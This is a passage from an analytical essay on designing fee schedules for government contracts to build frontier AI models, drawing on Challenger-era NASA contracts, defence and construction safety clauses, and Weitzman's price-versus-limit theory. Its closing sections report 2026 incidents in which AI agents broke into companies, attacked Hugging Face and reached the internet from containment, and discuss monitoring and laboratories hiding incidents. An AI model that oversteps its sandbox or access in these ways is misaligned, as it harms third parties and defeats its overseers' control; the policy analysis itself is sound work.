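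The contract also counted a flight as a success even if the motors had a dangerous fault, as long as they survived it. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Awarded Thiokol Bonus of $75 Million* (1986) reports that a House committee found there had been more than 25 leaks past the rubber seals in the booster joints before the accident. The committee complained that the contract had no penalty for such faults, and that Thiokol was eligible for a nearly maximum incentive fee of about $75 million. That figure seems to include much more than the incentives, because GAO counted $9.3 million in incentive fees for work before the accident under the production contract then in force, including $2.4 million for the successful performance of the first seven pairs of motors.

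NASA and Thiokol negotiated even the $10 million penalty. NASA wanted to avoid a long court case that might disrupt the shuttle programme, so it agreed not to reach a formal conclusion about Thiokol's responsibility. In return, Thiokol voluntarily gave up $10 million of fee. NASA also reimbursed the costs of an estimated $505 million of redesign and recovery work but paid no fee on it. Because the revised contract included other work that earned a fee, the maximum fee rose from $84.4 million to $86 million, even after the reduction.

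The case shows that a large fee reduction can be small compared with the harm, and that a buyer can find it hard to punish a supplier it still needs. It doesn't prove that Thiokol neglected the seals for money. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1986) warned that a sole supplier may lack the incentive to find and correct safety problems, because the chance of winning or losing a contract is a key incentive. The prospect of more work can also work against safety. NASA and Thiokol were negotiating another production contract on the day of the launch, and GAO thought Thiokol might claim that NASA had used economic pressure to get it to recommend flying.

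### Disasters that arrive too late

A penalty tied to actual disasters instead of test scores would seldom apply, because rare disasters seldom happen while the contract is running. Thiokol's first two production phases, which NASA treated as separate contracts, supplied motors for fifteen shuttle flights without a disaster, so such a penalty would have deducted nothing, just as if the motors were perfectly safe. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 54 per cent chance that all fifteen were safe.

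Suppose skipping the test campaign adds one percentage point a year to the chance of a disaster costing 10,000, and the contract lasts two years after delivery. The expected harm in those years is about 200. A fee reduction of 60 after a disaster would cost the laboratory only 1.2 in expectation, against the 16 it gains by skipping. The reduction would have to be 800 to outweigh that gain, or 3,300 if the laboratory also gained 50 commercially. Harm after the two years would not affect the fee.

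Courts could make a laboratory pay more than its fee. That may be enough for ordinary accidents, but liability is limited as a deterrent to the worst ones. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) restates the legal economist Steven Shavell's point that a party disregards liability above what it can pay. The prospect of a 10,000 disaster deters a laboratory with assets of 4,000 no more than the prospect of one costing 4,000. Trout notes that the hope of a government rescue can also limit what a company expects to lose. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) observes that not even governments could pay for an existential catastrophe.

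The same paper discusses Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts add punitive damages for smaller harms that tend to accompany uninsurable ones. Courts would then impose the penalty more often, but the paper describes the signal as probably too indirect to increase care much. A fee deduction for each seal leak, a simpler version of this idea, might have prompted Thiokol to repair the joint sooner, but it would also have given the company a reason to find fewer leaks.

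### The case for a price

People who favour a price can reply that every project has to trade some safety for something else. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president, accepted that the risk of space flight "cannot be totally eliminated". Nor can the risk of an AI model. The laboratory could always run another test campaign, but most buyers would want it to stop if the next one would take two months and cost 30 to protect a twentieth of a point.

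If the contract contains no price for safety, engineers and managers still trade safety against cost and schedule when they decide to stop testing, but nobody has written down the rate. With a declared value of 20 a point, the members of a joint project can work out that they are offering to give up three safety points to save two months and 30 in cost. They can then object before they sign. This is an advantage, although they could make the same calculation without putting the value in the fee.

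A limit also has a drawback, usually delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research, under a regulator who does not know how productive the safety research will be. A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. Gan's scenario allows a delay of 12 months, but the ceiling would require 25 if safety research proved half as productive as assumed, and 52 if it proved a quarter as productive. Under rules that fix the shares of computing, the dates stay the same and the risk varies. The figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research this way, but they do show that a firm safety limit can cause very long delays.

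### When a price beats a limit

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out when a regulator should set a price and when it should order a fixed amount. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, both methods give the same result. They differ when the producer learns its costs only after the regulator has chosen. The producer then delivers less under a price if the work is expensive and more if it is cheap, but delivers the same under a fixed amount either way.

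Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a limit is

Δ = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²)

C″ measures how quickly the cost of each further unit rises. B″ measures how quickly the value of each further unit changes, and is negative because each one is worth less than the last. σ² is the variance of the uncertainty about the cost of a further unit. A price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when costs curve more sharply than benefits.

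In the running example, suppose a safety point costs about 20 at the target, each further point costs 4 more than the last, and all these costs may turn out 8 higher or lower. The laboratory bears a fifth of the cost, so the fee of 4 a point makes it worth spending up to 20 on each point. If every point costs 8 more than expected, the laboratory stops two points short of the target, which saves 48 in total cost.

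| Fall in value with each further safety point | Value lost by stopping two points short | Advantage of a price over a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | +6 |
| 4 | 48 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | −32 |

In the top row, the two missing points would have cost more than they were worth, so the laboratory was right to stop. In the bottom row, each point below the target is worth much more than the one above it, so a shortfall does great damage and a surplus brings little benefit. Weitzman's example of such a threshold is the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

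Some safety qualities probably belong near the top of this table. A model that makes slightly fewer harmless factual mistakes is slightly better, so a price can reasonably be used to set how far the contractor goes in reducing them. Security against theft may be closer to the bottom. Protection that falls just short of stopping a determined thief may be worth little, and protection well beyond what is needed to stop one may add little more.

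Several features of frontier AI strengthen the case for a limit. A model that is unusually hard to make safe may also be unusually dangerous, in which case a price would lead the laboratory to cut back on safety work when it was most valuable. If each point in the top row were worth 8 more whenever it cost 8 more, and 8 less whenever it cost 8 less, the price's advantage of 6 would become a disadvantage of 10. Prices also work better with many independent producers, because those with low costs can do more of the work, but the project may have only one or two laboratories. Weitzman also observes that a price can be a poor choice when a pass-or-fail check is cheap and a continuous measurement is difficult, which is true of much safety evidence.

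Weitzman found that mistakes with prices can be far more damaging than mistakes with limits. A price can do enormous harm if benefits curve sharply or if the cost of each further unit hardly rises, and it is much better than a limit only in a narrow set of conditions. A planner who is unsure about the curves may therefore prefer a limit. Weitzman's formula for comparing the two is an approximation for fairly small uncertainties, so for frontier AI it can indicate which is better but not reliably by how much. Weitzman also points out that a regulator needs the same information to set the right limit as to set the right price, and the limit helps only if the regulator can enforce it.

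Legal thinking about precaution supports a similar position. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites European Commission guidance that the right level of protection "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". It also applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI, and argues that the possible harm justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence. Sunstein still wants governments to choose the cheapest effective means of reducing a risk. Applied to a fee contract, this would let the laboratory save money in how it meets a safety requirement, but not earn more by missing it.

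## Writing safety as a condition for payment

The laboratory in the running example skipped two months of safety tests, gaining 16 in fee (10 for time and 6 for cost) and losing only 12 for safety. A contract can counter this incentive by attaching more fee to each safety point, making other parts of the fee depend on safety, not rewarding the time and money saved by skipping tests, or holding fee back until more evidence comes in.

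The table compares these designs in millions of dollars, with safety now scored out of 100. The gate, the multiplier and the held-back fee each replace the price of $4 million per safety point. In this comparison, the laboratory gains nothing outside the contract.

| Design | Safety score with and without the tests | Change in fee from skipping | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 4 a point | Any fall of three points | +4 | Other rewards can outweigh it |
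| Gate at 90 on 60 of the fee | 92 and 89 | −16 on average | Luck decides close results |
| The same gate | 98 and 95 | +15.6 on average | Points well above the gate earn nothing |
| Multiplier on a fee of 60 | 95 and 92 | +0.8 | Weak when the fee is small |
| Multiplier on a fee of 100 | 95 and 92 | −7.2 | Points above 95 earn nothing |
| Separate account and paused clock, plus 4 a point | Any fall of three points | −12 | The laboratory can pass off other work as safety work |
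| 60 held back, with a 40% chance of discovery | Any | −8 on average | Someone has to keep looking after delivery |

### A gate on part of the fee

A safety gate is a condition that the laboratory must meet before it can collect some other part of its fee. Suppose 60 of the fee is payable only if evaluators measure a safety score of 90 or more. On average, the laboratory then earns:

fee from cost, time and capability − 60 × chance of failing the gate

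Whether a model passes depends partly on chance, because no safety test is exact. If the evaluators' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model with a true score of 92 passes 84 per cent of the time. If the laboratory skips the tests, the true score falls to 89 and the chance of passing falls to 31 per cent. The laboratory would gain 16 by skipping them but lose 32 on average, so it runs the tests.

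A laboratory with a safer model would skip them. If its true score falls from 98 to 95, it is still almost certain to pass, and its average loss is only 0.4. It can therefore give up some of its margin above the gate to work faster and save money. This does no harm if the project has no use for a score above 90. But if the project chose 90 as a bare minimum and hoped for more, the gate gives the laboratory no reason to provide it.

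The gate is also weak for low-scoring models. A laboratory whose model would score 88 even with the tests will probably fail anyway. Skipping them would lower the score to 85 but cost the laboratory only 9 on average, so it skips them too, although its model needs them most. With these figures, the gate deters a laboratory from skipping the tests only if its model's true score with them is between about 89 and 94.

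More accurate measurement strengthens the gate near the pass mark but slightly narrows the range of scores over which it has much effect. If the evaluators average four independent tests, their error halves, and falling from 92 to 89 costs the laboratory 49. If the laboratory could instead take the test three times and keep its best score, a model with a true score of 89 would pass 67 per cent of the time, and the same fall would cost only about 20. The contract should therefore use the average score from repeated tests.

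Errors also let some unsafe models through. To give any model with a true score below 90 less than a one in twenty chance of passing, the project has to set the pass mark at about 93.3. A model with a true score of 92 would then fail about three times in four. Even with the pass mark at 90, a laboratory that runs every test and whose model has a true score of 92 loses 9.5 on average through bad luck, and it will probably ask for a higher target fee to cover that.

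The project could instead make the 60 depend on whether the laboratory ran every test on an agreed list and handed over the raw results. Skipping the campaign would then cost the laboratory the full 60, whatever the model's score. But this condition covers only the listed tests, and a laboratory can still run those badly.

Neither kind of gate can outweigh a large enough gain outside the contract. If finishing two months early also brings the laboratory 50 in commercial sales, it gains 66 by skipping, and the completion gate takes away only 60. The score gate would have to cover 124 of the fee to deter the fall from 92 to 89, and the contract pays at most 140 in total.

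### A multiplier on the whole fee

A fee multiplier scales everything else the laboratory earns. Suppose it rises evenly from 0 at a safety score of 80 to 1 at 95:

fee = (safety score − 80) / 15 × fee from cost, time and capability

At a score of 95, a laboratory whose other results are worth 60 receives the full 60. If it skips the tests, its other results are worth 76, but its score falls to 92 and the multiplier to 0.8. It then receives 60.8, so it still gains 0.8 by skipping them. If its other results were worth 100, skipping the tests would raise them to 116, but the laboratory would receive 116 × 0.8 = 92.8, which is 7.2 less than if it had run the tests.

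The break-even fee is 64, below which a laboratory gains by skipping the tests. A laboratory that meets all its other targets earns 80 and would lose 3.2 by skipping them. The laboratory that was four months late and five capability points short earned 50, but would receive 66 × 0.8 = 52.8 if it skipped them, a gain of 2.8. Like a penalty with a minimum fee, a multiplier therefore protects safety least on a project that is going badly.

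The multiplier works better than the gate at low scores. A laboratory whose score falls from 92 to 89 has its multiplier cut from 0.8 to 0.6, so it loses a quarter of what it would otherwise have received. Skipping the tests then pays only if its other results are worth less than 48. Above 95 the multiplier stays at 1, so a laboratory with a score of 98 can skip the tests and keep the whole gain of 16.

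A multiplier also leaves the trade-offs between cost, time and capability unchanged. At 0.8, the laboratory keeps 16 cents of each dollar saved instead of 20, and earns 4 for each month saved and 1.6 for each capability point. A month is still worth as much as 25 in cost savings or 2.5 capability points. At a safety score of 80 or less, however, the laboratory earns nothing for any of them. It then has no financial reason to control its costs, which the project still reimburses.

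Commercial gains are a bigger problem here than for the gate because the multiplier doesn't apply to them. If skipping the tests also brings in 50 from sales, the laboratory's other results would have to be worth 314, nearly a third of the target cost, before losing three points deterred it.

### Taking away the reward for skipping

The gate and the multiplier are both meant to outweigh the 16, but they leave it in place. The project can remove it by paying for safety work from a separate account and pausing the schedule while that work is under way.

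The original target cost of 1,000 included 30 for the test campaign. The project moves that 30 into the separate account, reimburses it in full and lowers the target for all other costs to 970. It also takes the two months of testing out of the schedule, then moves the delivery date back by a day for each day of approved testing. The cost and time parts of the formula become:

0.2 × (970 − costs other than safety work) + 5 × months early, not counting approved testing

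A laboratory that runs the tests spends 970 on everything else and delivers on the adjusted date. A laboratory that skips them also spends 970 and delivers exactly on time, because its date has not been moved back. Skipping the tests therefore no longer earns the gains of 10 and 6. If the contract still pays 4 for each safety point, a laboratory that skips the tests now loses 12, so a price that was too low to deter skipping before is now high enough.

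The project has to adjust both targets. If it pays for the tests separately but leaves the shared target at 1,000, the laboratory collects an extra 6 whether or not it runs them.

RMIT University's *The Use of Commercial Frameworks to Drive Exceptional Health & Safety Performance* (2016) describes the Pay for Safety Scheme, which public clients in Hong Kong have used for construction since 1996. The client reserves about 2 per cent of the contract sum in a separate safety account for listed items such as a safety plan, a safety officer, weekly inspections and training. Contractors don't compete on the price of these items, so they can't win work by cutting them. They receive the money only after an independent audit certifies that they did the work.

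Between 1998 and 2007, the accident rate in Hong Kong construction fell by 75.6 per cent and the fatality rate by 46.6 per cent. The scheme may have contributed, but the figures begin two years after it did and cover the whole industry, including many private sites that never joined. According to RMIT University, several safety measures probably contributed, and the effect of this one cannot be isolated. Deaths are harder to hide than minor injuries, so the larger fall in accidents might partly reflect less reporting. Critics found the scheme bureaucratic and expensive.

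The account is easy to abuse because the laboratory bears none of its costs. If the laboratory charges 10 of ordinary engineering to the account, the laboratory's fee rises by 2. It also has no reason to run the tests cheaply, so a test campaign that should cost 30 could cost 60. Some work is also hard to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell.

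Pausing the schedule clock for safety tests creates a larger incentive for abuse. A laboratory that is two months late could announce a safety campaign and use the time to catch up on ordinary development. It would avoid a penalty of 10, as much as it would have earned in time bonuses by skipping the tests if the clock had kept running. To prevent this, the evaluators could take a fixed copy of the model when the pause begins and check the laboratory's computing records for other training on the project. If development can sensibly continue during the tests, the clock should stop only for the delay they cause.

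Building contracts already handle similar problems. The Australian state of Victoria has a standard set of contracts in which client and contractor share savings and overruns against a target cost. *Incentivised Target Cost Contract Suite Commercial Principles* (2024), by Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance, explains the reasons for the terms. The targets can change if, among other events, spending exceeds the sum set aside for an uncertain item or work is suspended through no fault of the contractor. If the client causes a delay by breaching the contract, the contractor gets a higher target cost only if it has also won an extension of time, and only for time-dependent costs.

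The project's officials may also refuse a pause in the schedule or end it early, because each month of testing costs the project 25 in lost value and managers may be under pressure to deliver. The independent evaluators should decide whether to pause and when to resume. They could also approve extra spending from the safety account, so that the laboratory could follow up an unexpected result without reducing its fee.

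None of this removes the commercial reason to hurry, unless the contract bars the laboratory from releasing its own version until the tests are complete.

### Fee held back after delivery

Some faults come to light only after the project has accepted the model. The project can hold part of the fee in escrow, an account neither side can draw on alone, and release it later if no serious harm or concealment has appeared. With 60 in the account, the laboratory loses on average:

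60 × the increase in the chance of forfeiting it

Skipping the tests therefore has to raise that chance by more than 27 percentage points for the expected loss to exceed the gain of 16. If a disaster were the sole trigger for forfeiture, the laboratory would lose only about 1.8 on average over three years in escrow, at the one extra percentage point a year assumed earlier. The project needs a more likely trigger, such as an audit that finds missing or altered test records. If continued audits had a 40 per cent chance of discovering the skipped tests, the laboratory would lose 24 on average.

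Holding money back also makes it worth less. A payment of 60 made in three years without interest is worth 45 today to a laboratory that discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. The laboratory would probably want a higher fee, and the chance of discovery would have to rise to 35 per cent to deter it. Paying interest on the account would reduce both problems.

American buyers use milder forms of delayed payment. Under NASA's award-fee rules (2025), when the quality of the work can't be judged until the contract ends, only the last evaluation is final. Before then, the contractor can receive at most 80 per cent of the fee allocated to each period, and it must refund any amount it has been paid above what the final evaluation awards. The Department of War normally leaves at least 40 per cent of an award fee for the final evaluation, which would be 24 out of 60. Both final evaluations happen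 when the contract ends, but a fault in an AI model might appear much later.

For most hardware contracts above $25 million, NASA also requires an incentive based on how the hardware performs after delivery. For example, the contractor has to pay money back if a spacecraft works for less time than the contract's standard. For the first two units under an award-fee contract, the contractor can owe at most the award fee it has earned. From the third unit on, it can owe up to the full award fee it could have earned, so a contractor with poor ratings might have to repay more than it received.

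Recovering money is harder than withholding it. A young laboratory may have spent its fee on computing or gone out of business, or its owners may have signed the contract through a subsidiary with few assets. Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance deals with this by requiring performance bonds and a parent company guarantee, and checking that the parent keeps enough assets to honour it. But the department also limits the contractor's total liability to half of the target cost, with some exceptions. In the running example, the limit would be 500, which is far more than any fee reduction but only a twentieth of a disaster costing 10,000.

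An escrow account avoids the problem of collecting forfeited money from the laboratory, but it can hold no more than the laboratory agreed to leave in it. The contract should also say who receives forfeited money. If it goes back to the project, the officials who decide whether the laboratory concealed something would gain budget by finding that it did. Sending the money to a fund for safety research would remove that incentive.

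### Safety conditions in existing contracts

American safety conditions mostly apply to award fees. The Department of Defense applies its rule on serious injuries to government personnel through a standard clause, *Award Fee Reduction or Denial for Jeopardizing the Health or Safety* (2011). The clause implements section 823 of the defence authorisation act for 2010, according to the department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Award-Fee Reductions for Health and Safety Issues* (2010). It says the government "may reduce or deny the award fee" for the period of the incident, so any cut is discretionary.

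The definitions narrow the rule further. An injury counts as serious only if it causes permanent disability, and a finding of fault usually counts only if it costs the contractor at least a set amount, such as a $5,000 fine. A settlement counts only if the contractor acknowledges fault. Morton Thiokol's agreement with NASA after the Challenger accident, which left open who was responsible, would probably not have qualified.

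Contracting officers must put this clause in every defence contract with an award fee. It is unclear how often they have cut a fee under it. A contract with only a formula fee isn't required to include the clause, so a frontier AI contract modelled on the running example could omit it.

NASA's conditions are broader. Its *Major breach of safety or security* (2002) makes safety "a material part of this contract" and puts the public first among those it protects. A major breach of safety is an act or omission that leads to a death, a mission failure or at least $1 million of damage. Wilful or repeated violations of workplace safety law also count. The contractor must report the breach, and NASA may end the contract. Theft above $250,000 is a major breach of security, so the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would almost certainly qualify.

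According to NASA's *Safety and Health-Alternate 1 to Major Breach of Safety or Security Clause* (2005), the agency has required the clause since July 2000 in new contracts worth more than $500,000. NASA is keeping the clause in the current rewrite of its rules.

When safety is part of the evaluation, NASA requires the award-fee plan to allow an overall rating of unsatisfactory after a major safety breach, however good the other results. That rating earns no fee. Suppose an award-fee pool of 60 is split evenly over six periods and a major breach occurs in the third. If the official gives the unsatisfactory rating, the contractor loses that period's 10. On a contract for a finished item, the total pool also falls to 50, so that a good final evaluation can't restore the lost fee.

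Under the same rules, a contractor that spends less than the estimate should normally get the highest cost rating only if all its other ratings are very good or better. NASA calls it "both undesirable and counterproductive" to reward savings that directly harm safety. With this gate, the contractor in the skipped-test example could lose the 6 for lower costs but would keep the 10 for earlier delivery.

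All of NASA's triggers are actual breaches, though, so near misses mostly don't count. The leaks past Thiokol's seals before the Challenger accident would have triggered nothing as long as they caused no death, failed mission or expensive damage. An AI contract that copied NASA's definition would not count a model's failed attempt to escape its test environment.

The US Department of Energy can also reduce the fees of contractors that run its sites, in the worst cases to zero, for serious safety or security failures.

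Victoria's standard terms come closer to a formula. *Schedule 5* (2024), a template by the state's Department of Treasury and Finance, creates a pool of performance rewards, normally 3 per cent of target cost when contractors have competed on that target. At least half of the pool must depend on time. Safety performance can only reduce the pool, by up to 20 per cent under the suggested weights. Each death or permanent disability also removes half of the pool, apparently without proof of negligence.

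With a target cost of 1,000, the pool would be about 30. Timely completion would be worth at least 15, ordinary safety failures would cost the contractor at most 6, and a death would cost it 15. The contractor also keeps a suggested 30 per cent of any saving, up to a limit, and a death does not reduce that share. Saving 50 would therefore earn the contractor 15, as much as it would lose for a death. Finishing 180 days late, however, cancels its share of savings. The template treats safety as something the contractor owes rather than something the client buys, but its amounts still favour speed. The deduction for a death is only part of what a builder would lose, because it also faces prosecution and claims for damages.

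Australian alliances, in which a client and its contractors work as one team and share savings and overruns, have also moved away from safety bonuses. RMIT University reports that some earlier projects paid bonuses for safety above a minimum level. More recent ones instead put part of the contractors' share of savings at risk if safety falls below a set level or a serious incident occurs. Clients came to see safety as part of doing the job properly, and the law required them to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable in any case.

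It is doubtful that the money made much difference. RMIT's researchers interviewed 32 people from projects in Australia, Britain and the United States. Large contractors said financial incentives did not change how they managed safety, and warned that a contractor can add the risk of a large penalty to its price. Contractors have an interest in arguing against penalties, but clients were also unsure what effect the incentives had.

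The overseas projects that the study presented as models had no safety payments. They included construction for the London 2012 Olympics and Crossrail, a railway under London. The clients set high expectations from the start, published comparisons between contractors and worked closely with them on problems. Contractors used good safety records to win later work. Because the researchers chose these projects for their success, the cases don't show that a safety payment would have made no difference. They do suggest that a contractor can benefit from a reputation for safety if later customers care about it. A frontier laboratory's customers may care more about capability and price.

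### Concealment and pressure on evaluators

An all-or-nothing gate gives the laboratory a strong reason to dispute a close result. If the evaluators measure 89.5, another half a point is worth 60 under the gate, compared with 2.7 under the multiplier with 80 at stake and 2 under the original price. The laboratory will therefore put far more effort into lawyers, technical objections and friendly persuasion under the gate.

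A gate also gives the laboratory more reason to hide a fault. If a hidden fault has the same one in ten chance of being discovered as the unreported incidents above, the penalty for hiding one that would fail the gate has to exceed 600, more than four times the maximum fee. A gate therefore shouldn't depend on the laboratory's own reports.

Sliding scales don't remove the problem. Clients and contractors told RMIT University researchers about under-reporting and manipulated data on projects that linked payments to injury rates. Their study found that this could happen with bonuses as well as penalties. When projects counted safety activities instead, some teams focused on the count itself. One project stopped counting managers' site inspections and instead measured how many of the problems found in them had been fixed.

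Deaths and destroyed spacecraft are hard to hide, which is one reason they work as conditions in the NASA and Victorian contracts. Even there, whether an accident counts can depend on judgement, because one that a contractor values at $990,000 falls just short of NASA's $1 million threshold. An AI laboratory can conceal much more, because an altered test record or a discarded result may leave no visible damage.

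Rules for building defects suggest a way to encourage laboratories to report faults. Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance reimburses the cost of correcting a defect if the contractor finds and fixes it before completion and without a formal notice from the state. After a notice or completion, the contractor pays. The buyer of an AI model could likewise pay to repair faults the laboratory reports, exclude the repair time from the schedule, and then test the repaired model at the gate. A laboratory that hid a fault would lose the held-back fee if an audit found it.

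Evaluators need protection from the buyer as well as the laboratory. For development programmes with lifetime costs of $1 billion or more, NASA sends proposed award fees to an independent panel before the official decides. The panel includes a manager from a different programme and the director of a different NASA centre. If a final score differs from the average of the earlier ones by eight percentage points, a more senior official may have to approve it. An AI project could also split the scoring among several evaluators and have another office add up the results, so that no evaluator knows how close the total is to 90.

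A failed gate is also a problem for the project, which has spent about 1,000 on a model it can't use. Its officials may want to waive the condition, and the laboratory will know this. If the laboratory expects a waiver half the time, skipping the tests with a true score of 92 costs it 16 on average instead of 32, which equals what it gains by skipping them. The decision to waive should therefore belong to someone who isn't responsible for the delivery date, and each member of a joint project should receive the reasons for the decision in writing.

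## Drafting and testing a complete fee schedule for an AI development contract

The illustrative schedule below combines the terms worked out so far into one contract for the running example. No buyer has used it, and a real project would have to replace every figure with its own. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Part of the schedule | Term |
|---|---|
| Fee formula | 80 + 0.2 × (970 − costs outside the safety account) + 5 × months early + 2 × capability points above target |
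| Fee limits | At least 20 and at most 140 |
| Safety bonus | None |
| Training gate | The laboratory may start the main training run only when independent evaluators confirm that its containment, monitoring and protection of the weights meet an agreed list |
| Delivery gate | The laboratory has run every listed test and handed over the raw results, the model averages at least 90 over four safety tests, and the evaluators accept the safety case |
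| Safety account | 30 at signing, which the project reimburses in full; only the evaluators can approve more |
| Delivery clock | Stops for approved tests and safety pauses, and while the laboratory repairs a hazard it has reported |
| Escrow | All fee above 20, for 24 months, with interest |

The training gate works through cost reimbursement instead of the fee. If the laboratory starts the main run without approval, the project never reimburses the computing cost. For a run costing 300, the laboratory would lose five times the 60 of target fee that depends on the delivery gate.

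Passing the training gate earns no bonus. In its 2016 guidance, the Department of Defense advises against most interim incentive payments, because the project may later fail and the buyer may be unable to recover the money. The guidance makes exceptions for satellites and ships, which can take seven or eight years to deliver. An AI laboratory is reimbursed for its costs during the work, so it has less need for an early fee.

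The key rule, in plain words, could read:

> The project pays no fee above $20 million until the independent evaluators confirm in writing that the model has passed the delivery gate. Lower costs, earlier delivery or a higher capability score cannot make up for failing it. The laboratory loses no fee for a hazard that it reports within five working days of finding it, or for the time and money it spends on repairs that the evaluators approve. If the evaluators find within 24 months of delivery that the laboratory hid a hazard or altered a test record, the laboratory forfeits everything in escrow to a fund for safety research.

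A laboratory does not forfeit the escrow for serious harm alone, because that would give it a financial reason to hide a fault it discovered after delivery. The drawback is that a careless but honest laboratory keeps its fee, and any penalty has to come from the courts.

### The order of calculation

Suppose the laboratory spends 1,000 on ordinary work and 45 on safety, and delivers a model three capability points above target. The contract allows 22 months for everything except approved safety work.

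1. The evaluators confirm that the model has passed the delivery gate. If it hasn't, the fee is 20 and the calculation stops.
2. The auditors take the 45 in the safety account out of the total, which leaves 1,000.
3. The evaluators add up the time for which the clock stopped. It stopped for three months, so delivery was due in month 25. The laboratory submitted the model in month 24, one month early.
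4. The contracting officer adjusts the targets for agreed changes and for delays the project caused. In this case there were none.
5. The formula gives 80 + 0.2 × (970 − 1,000) + 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 85.
6. The contracting officer applies the limits. The result lies between 20 and 140, so it stands.
7. The project pays 20 and puts 65 in escrow.

The contract has to apply the gate first. If it instead deducted 60 for a failed gate before applying the maximum of 140, a laboratory with a formula result of 200 would still receive 140, the same fee as if it had passed.

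### The finance officer's test

Before signing, the laboratory's finance officer will work out what each choice earns and when the money arrives. The Department of Defense's *Incentives Guidebook* says companies judge government work by its payback period, net present value and internal rate of return. Officials usually use "risk" to mean technical or cost problems, while a company uses it to mean the chance of missing its financial objectives.

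The escrow affects all of these. If it pays 4 per cent interest and the laboratory discounts future income at 10 per cent, the 60 in escrow is worth 53.6 on the day of delivery, and the on-target fee is worth 73.6 instead of 80.

The next table compares the schedule with the earlier formula, which covered cost, time and capability but had no safety terms. In the third case, the laboratory finds a hazard and stops for three months, and the repair and idle resources cost 60. In the fourth, the same hazard causes an incident, such as an agent reaching the internet, and the laboratory hides it. In the fifth, a customer offers 200 for immediate access to the model, and the laboratory skips the tests so it can accept.

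| Case | Fee with no safety terms | Paid at delivery | Released after 24 months | Does the schedule handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on target | 80 | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| Testing cut short | 96 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Hazard found and work paused | 53 | 20 | 60 | Yes, at the project's expense |
| Incident hidden and found a year later | 80 | 20 | 0 | Partly |
| Commercial offer of 200 | 96, plus the 200 | 20, plus the 200 | 0 | No |

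Previously, the laboratory earned an extra 16 by skipping the tests. Now it loses 60 if it skips them, though it can recover that amount by running the tests afterwards and passing.

The hazard no longer reduces the laboratory's fee, but the project loses 135, because it pays the 60 and waits three months for a model whose delivery is worth 25 a month. The laboratory has no financial reason to end the pause quickly, or to train more carefully to avoid the next one. A project worried about this could stop the clock for the first three months of repairs and then run it at half rate, which would cost the laboratory 2.5 a month. The rate should be low because it would bring back some pressure to hurry.

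Reporting the incident doesn't reduce the laboratory's fee, so hiding it gains nothing in fee. However, reporting might delay a commercial launch. At the 40 per cent chance of discovery assumed earlier, hiding the incident costs 24 on average. If the launch were worth 50, the laboratory would gain by hiding the incident unless the chance of discovery exceeded 83 per cent.

The rule also has to define when a late report becomes a hidden incident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic found three intrusions of its own by reviewing 141,000 past evaluation runs. A deadline that ran from the date of an incident would punish a laboratory for searching its old records, so the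 illustrative rule starts the deadline on the day the laboratory finds the hazard. To apply it, the evaluators need to see what the laboratory's staff knew and when.

The table has no row for a hazard that nobody finds. After studying its incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A model with an undetected hazard could pass the delivery gate without the laboratory hiding anything, and the laboratory would collect the whole fee.

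### What the schedule cannot outbid

The fee schedule does not give the laboratory enough reason to refuse the commercial offer. The laboratory gets 220 by accepting the offer and 80 by refusing it. Even if the project withheld the entire fee, accepting would still earn 200. The laboratory might not have to give up any fee, since it can collect 280 by selling its own version first and then running the project's tests.

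The contract therefore needs to control release. It could bar the laboratory from selling or deploying any model trained with project money or computing until that model passes the delivery gate. This would be easier to enforce if the project owned the computers holding the weights, because it could then refuse access. A damages clause could also help, but only if the damages can exceed the commercial gain, which the parties won't know when they sign.

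The evaluators should also have the right to stop work immediately, without first showing that the laboratory has broken the contract. The clause should set a deadline for the laboratory to act. In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity behind a most-serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, OpenAI far exceeded its own limit.

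None of this applies to a commercial model that the laboratory trains separately with its own money, but an industry-wide rule could. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Such a rule would also reduce the advantage a rival gains when one laboratory waits.

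### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed frontier work in 2026, so there are real cases to set against the schedule.

OpenAI's summer pause was several separate pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then cleared the affected workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August and that some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September. Under a contract, the evaluators would have to decide how much each stoppage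 delayed delivery, because adding the stoppages together would give the laboratory too much time.

Monitoring also has a continuing cost, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20 per cent of the computing used by the monitored models. If that computing cost the project 100, monitoring would add 20. Without a safety account, the laboratory would lose 4 of its fee by keeping the monitors running.

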